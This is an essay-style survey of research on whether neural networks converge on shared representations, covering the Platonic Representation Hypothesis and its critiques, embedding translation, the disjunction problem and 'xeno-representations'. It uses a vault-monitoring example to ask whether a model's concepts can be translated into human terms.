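Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a wide range of visual tasks were more alike than those that did badly. Huh and colleagues then compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with the vision models, although they had been trained only on words. The highest score for this agreement was about 0.16. With 1,024 pairs and k = 10, the models shared between one and two neighbours out of ten on average, compared with about 0.1 neighbours by chance. The researchers left open whether a score this low indicates strong agreement with some noise or large differences that still need explaining.

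"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" proposes that networks are converging on one statistical model of reality, which it calls the platonic representation after Plato's theory of ideal forms. It gives three reasons. Fewer representations suit a model that must do many tasks. A larger model is more likely to reach the best one. Deep networks also tend towards simple solutions, and the paper suggests this tendency grows with size. The first reason fits the results from the small networks that had fewer explanations when they learned more tasks. The third would make large models more alike, but a representation that is simple for a network need not be simple to translate into human terms.

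Huh and colleagues also prove that convergence would happen in an idealized world. A contrastive learner, which learns to tell observations that occur close together in time from randomly paired ones, gives each observation a vector f. With enough data and a suitable world, these vectors satisfy:

f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))] + constant

P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together. If each occurs in 1 per cent of short periods and both occur in 0.1 per cent, they occur together 10 times as often as they would by chance, so their vectors get a high dot product. The proof assumes that each observation corresponds to exactly one event. Pictures and sentences about the same events then have the same probabilities, so image models and language models learn the same dot products.

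This assumption fails in the SmartVault's most important case, because a quiet night and a perfectly hidden theft produce the same video. The researchers acknowledge the general problem, noting that a caption omits most of what a picture shows and that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that when observations lose information, models can agree only up to a limit set by what the observations share.

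Two models could have identical dot products between their representations and still use different directions for "diamond", because rotating all of a model's representations together leaves their dot products unchanged. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about what the representations are converging to.

### Translation without a dictionary

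If two models arrange inputs in the same way, the arrangement might be enough to translate between them. Suppose each model represents the same three sentences as points, and the distances between the points are 3, 4 and 5 in both models. Only one way of matching one model's points to the other's preserves all three distances. If the distances were all equal, all six possible matchings would preserve them.

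Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, used this idea to translate between text embeddings, the vectors that models assign to whole texts. They had embeddings from two models but no examples of which vectors represented the same text. They trained a translator so that its output resembled the second model's vectors and translating back recovered the original. The cosine similarity between the translated and correct vectors reached 0.92 in the best cases, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. According to *Representing Beauty* (2025), the researchers call this the strong version of the platonic hypothesis because it requires the models to share more than local neighbourhoods.

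This is encouraging, because Putnam's argument relied on freely rearranging every word's referent, and here a rearrangement that ignored the distances would fail. But both models had learned from human text, and both vectors summarized the same kind of input. To translate into a person's concepts this way, researchers would need a comparable map of how the person represents the world, and enough of that map would have to match the predictor's even where the predictor knows more.

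### Are larger models really more alike?

Critics have since found several problems with the evidence for convergence. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that some similarity scores rise with model size even when two models have nothing in common. Wider models have more activation dimensions, and when there are many dimensions compared with the number of inputs, unrelated models can look similar by chance. Deeper models have more chances of a high score because researchers usually compare every pair of layers and report the highest score. Two models with 10 layers each have 100 pairs to compare, while two with 40 layers each have 1,600.

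To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs of one model, so that its pictures no longer matched the other model's captions, and repeated the whole comparison many times. They chose a threshold τ that few of the shuffled comparisons exceeded, then rescaled the real score s:

calibrated score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

For example, a score of 0.5 becomes about 0.17 if the threshold is 0.4.

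Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. One common measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities among all the inputs at once. Calibration reduced its correlation with the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are close together but not on the distances between them, and named this the Aristotelian hypothesis. They describe the wider trend as largely disappearing, although a correlation of 0.45 remains.

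Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that models agree closely even on neighbours. In a set of only 1,024 pictures, an image's nearest neighbour may not be very similar to it, and two models may agree because neither has a better option. With millions of pictures and captions, a vision model might match a photo of a car to one of a car in the same pose, while a language model matches the photo's caption to one about the same make of car.

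When the researchers increased the collection to 15 million pairs, the score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. This is still thousands of times higher than chance, but the models shared fewer than one neighbour in a hundred. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. When Koepke and colleagues instead compared the nearest 1 per cent of the collection, the agreement between pictures and text stayed stable as the collection grew.

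On a standard collection of photographs, agreement between vision and language models improved as captions got longer, but levelled off at between 100 and 250 words. On one measure of the full ordering of distances, it remained at 51 to 58 per cent of the level among vision models. Each kind of model represented fine details consistently but arranged them in its own way.

This affects which questions a shared structure could help answer. The two kinds of model might well agree about whether a vault contains a diamond or is empty, because that difference is coarse. The difference between a diamond and a good fake is much finer, and a thief would exploit it.

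Another critique, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026), separates how far apart the compared inputs are from whether the measure uses actual distances, two questions that earlier studies had mixed together. The researchers joined all the inputs in each model into a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects them all. The trees of larger models had more links in common, and their nearest neighbours also matched more. When the researchers also required the lengths of the shared links to match, both trends weakened. They concluded that models converge on a global structure of relations but much less on distances.

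Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, re-examined all four studies and found that each conclusion depends on the chosen measure. Every spanning tree links each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88 per cent of the links that the vision and language models shared. The trees therefore mostly repeat the evidence from neighbours. Shi and colleagues also attribute part of the fall in Koepke and colleagues' scores to the larger collection, which makes the comparison finer.

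The correction for chance can itself distort the trend, because it compares the highest score across all layers with the highest chance score, and the chance score can grow faster than the real one as models get larger. For one family of language models, the correction turned a positive trend of 0.68 into a negative one of −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead, the trend stayed positive. They regard global convergence as an open question, which seems right. The agreement on rough neighbourhoods is well established, but claims about finer structure depend on the method.

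### What training leaves undecided

Shi and colleagues also ask what determines a network's internal distances when several sets of distances would serve its task equally well. They consider a linear autoencoder, which turns an input x into internal variables Ex and reconstructs the input as WEx. For any reversible matrix V, we can replace E with VE and W with WV⁻¹:

WV⁻¹ × VEx = WEx

Two versions of a network can produce the same reconstruction for every input, so no amount of data can distinguish them. For example, one version might store an internal variable at ten times its size in the other, then divide by ten when using it. This rescaling changes which inputs are close together inside the network.

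In this simple model, the training procedure determines the stretching. Under idealized gradient descent, the stretching depends on the starting weights, so two runs generally end with different distances however much data they use. Adding weight decay, a penalty on the squares of the weights, removes this difference. Weight decay still allows rotations, so two runs can have all the same distances even if neither has a separate variable for the diamond.

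The theorem partly explains why a network learns one representation rather than another, but only for a very simple network. Several of its predictions were wrong for some trained networks that didn't meet its assumptions.

### Comparing models with people

For translation, agreement between a model and a person matters more than agreement between models. Some of the evidence suggests that models and people do agree. Abdou and colleagues, cited by Huh and colleagues, found that language models trained only on text place colours at distances similar to those people perceive, and that larger models match people more closely. Huh and colleagues reproduced the human layout in language models and obtained a similar one from how often colours appear together in photographs.

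Results for everyday objects are less clear. *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2023) compared vision models with people who had to pick the odd one out of three pictures. A model's training data and objective had a much larger effect on how well it matched people's choices than its size and architecture, which had almost none.

Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Ontological Commitment in Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, tried to extract hierarchies of categories from versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. They grouped the model's vectors for classes such as "cat", "dog" and "car", then named each group after the closest concept in a list, such as "animal". A large version scored 92 per cent for agreement with human categories, and a smaller one scored 46 per cent. But the two versions also had different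 architectures, and the researchers had chosen better wording for the larger one's inputs, so size may not explain the difference.

The researchers also give an example of a plausible hierarchy that could rest on the wrong distinction. A model might separate frogs from cats, dogs and horses because frogs are amphibians and the others are mammals, or because the animals usually appear against different backgrounds. A person could mistake a grouping by background for a biological one if the pictures didn't distinguish between the two explanations.

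Observation therefore gives some evidence that larger models become more alike, and weaker evidence that they become more like us. The effect of size is hard to isolate because larger models usually also have more data and more training. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* argues that model capacity alone probably can't explain alignment, because a representation also depends on the data.

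More importantly, none of these studies measures how complex a correct translator would have to be. The argument from size was about a predictor whose variables become finer and more numerous as it grows. A model could share our rough categories and still require a very long translation for one particular fact. These comparisons also use inputs that people already understand, so they include no cases like an undetected theft.

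### Similarity and reference

Even if two predictors trained separately on the SmartVault's footage had exactly the same geometry, their shared state for "diamond" might not represent the diamond itself. It could stand for "the camera shows a diamond", and both would still have it because they learned from the same camera.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, connect this difficulty with what the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. Suppose a brain state usually occurs when someone sees a dog, but a horse in bad light sometimes causes it too. We want to say that the state represents a dog and that the horse causes a mistake. But if the state represents whatever causes it, it represents "a dog or a horse in bad light", and there is no mistake. The same problem arises in the vault if a state is active for both real diamonds and good fakes.

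Similarity measures can't resolve this, because they compare activation patterns without determining what the patterns represent. Landau and Keren think looking at a state's function is more promising. In teleosemantics, a family of theories about mental content, a state represents what it has the function of indicating. In the older theories, this function comes from evolution. Landau and Keren prefer the philosopher Nicholas Shea's version, in which learning can also give a state its function, and what matters is how other parts of the system use the state to succeed at a task.

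This lets researchers study a state by tracing how later layers use it, but it doesn't obviously favour the reading on which the state represents the diamond. The predictor's task is to forecast video, so one could argue either that the state's function is to indicate what the camera will show, or that it helps the forecast by tracking a real object that will still be there when the camera moves. The two accounts agree in ordinary cases, so researchers would have to find cases where only one of them explains how the network uses the state.

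Landau and Keren take Gröger and colleagues' result as a practical version of Fodor's philosophical problem, because accidental correlations become more common in larger models. The comparison is helpful but incomplete. Calibration can show that two models are more alike than expected by chance, but Fodor's problem remains even when none of the similarity is accidental.

### Concepts that people lack

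All these comparisons start from human concepts. A predictor might also use concepts that people don't have. Chess offers a way to study such concepts, because chess programs play better than any person.

In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for such concepts in AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself. They searched its activations for directions that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from weaker alternatives, and kept those that appeared more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human games. They also required each concept to be teachable, which they tested by training another network on example positions and checking whether its choice of moves improved.

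Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new positions. All four did better the second time. The study had few players and no comparison group, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. Still, it suggests that people can learn part of a model's ontology from examples, even when nobody has a word for that part. Chess is a favourable case, because the program can demonstrate a good move and the players already understand the board and the aim of the game. A person learning a predictor's concept of a secure vault would have no similar, independent way to check what they had learned.

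Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, consider a stronger possibility, that a language model uses distinctions people can't adequately express at all. They call these xeno-representations. If M is the set of distinctions a model represents and uses, and H is the subset that people can relate to their own concepts, the xeno-representations are the rest:

X = M \ H

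The researchers separate identifying a state from interpreting it. Someone could locate a state, measure when it is active, and show that changing it changes the model's behaviour, without being able to say what it means. In one of their hypothetical examples, a single feature responds to a false promise, an unexpected turn in a piece of music, an exception that changes how a legal rule applies, and a late branch that changes a program's result. "A surprise" roughly describes what these have in common, but the model might be using a more exact concept.

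Pierucci and colleagues use a counting argument to support the possibility that a trained model uses concepts people can't understand. If a network's internal states form an infinite set, there are more ways to divide them into two groups than there are finite descriptions. A real network has finitely many states, but the number of divisions is still enormous. Ten units that are each either on or off have 1,024 possible states, and there are 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to choose a group of those states, a number with 309 digits. Almost all these groups are arbitrary and useless to a network, though, and Pierucci and colleagues accept that only experiments can show whether a trained model uses any that people can't understand.

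Their more convincing argument is that most methods begin with a human label, so naturally they mostly find human concepts. Othello-GPT shows the effect on a small scale, because the first probes looked for black and white. That mismatch disappeared once somebody thought of "mine" and "yours", however, so a state that nobody has interpreted may still match a human concept that nobody has tried.

Convergence between models wouldn't show that their concepts match ours either, since two models could share a concept that people lack. Larger models might have more such concepts, or just more detailed versions of familiar ones. For example, Pierucci and colleagues cite work by Zhao and colleagues in which larger language models organized emotions into more complex hierarchies. That complexity alone doesn't show that people couldn't follow the distinctions.

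Some recent work tries to find which states a model can put into words. According to Pierucci and colleagues, Gurnee and colleagues developed the Jacobian lens, a method that looks for patterns of activity that make particular words more likely later in the model's output. The set of these patterns, which they call J-space, covers only part of the model's internal activity. A state outside J-space could still hold something familiar that the model doesn't normally report. Even a state in J-space could be misleading, if the word it makes more likely is the one a human observer would use.

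To find a true xeno-representation, Pierucci and colleagues would look for a state that recurs across many inputs and has specific, repeatable effects, but for which every interpretation method gives weak or unstable descriptions. They compare such states with matched random changes to the network to rule out general disruption as the cause of the effects. Developers could use such a state as a warning sign without translating it, for example by rejecting any plan that activates it. But they would first have to learn that it accompanies hidden thefts, which again requires having detected some thefts.
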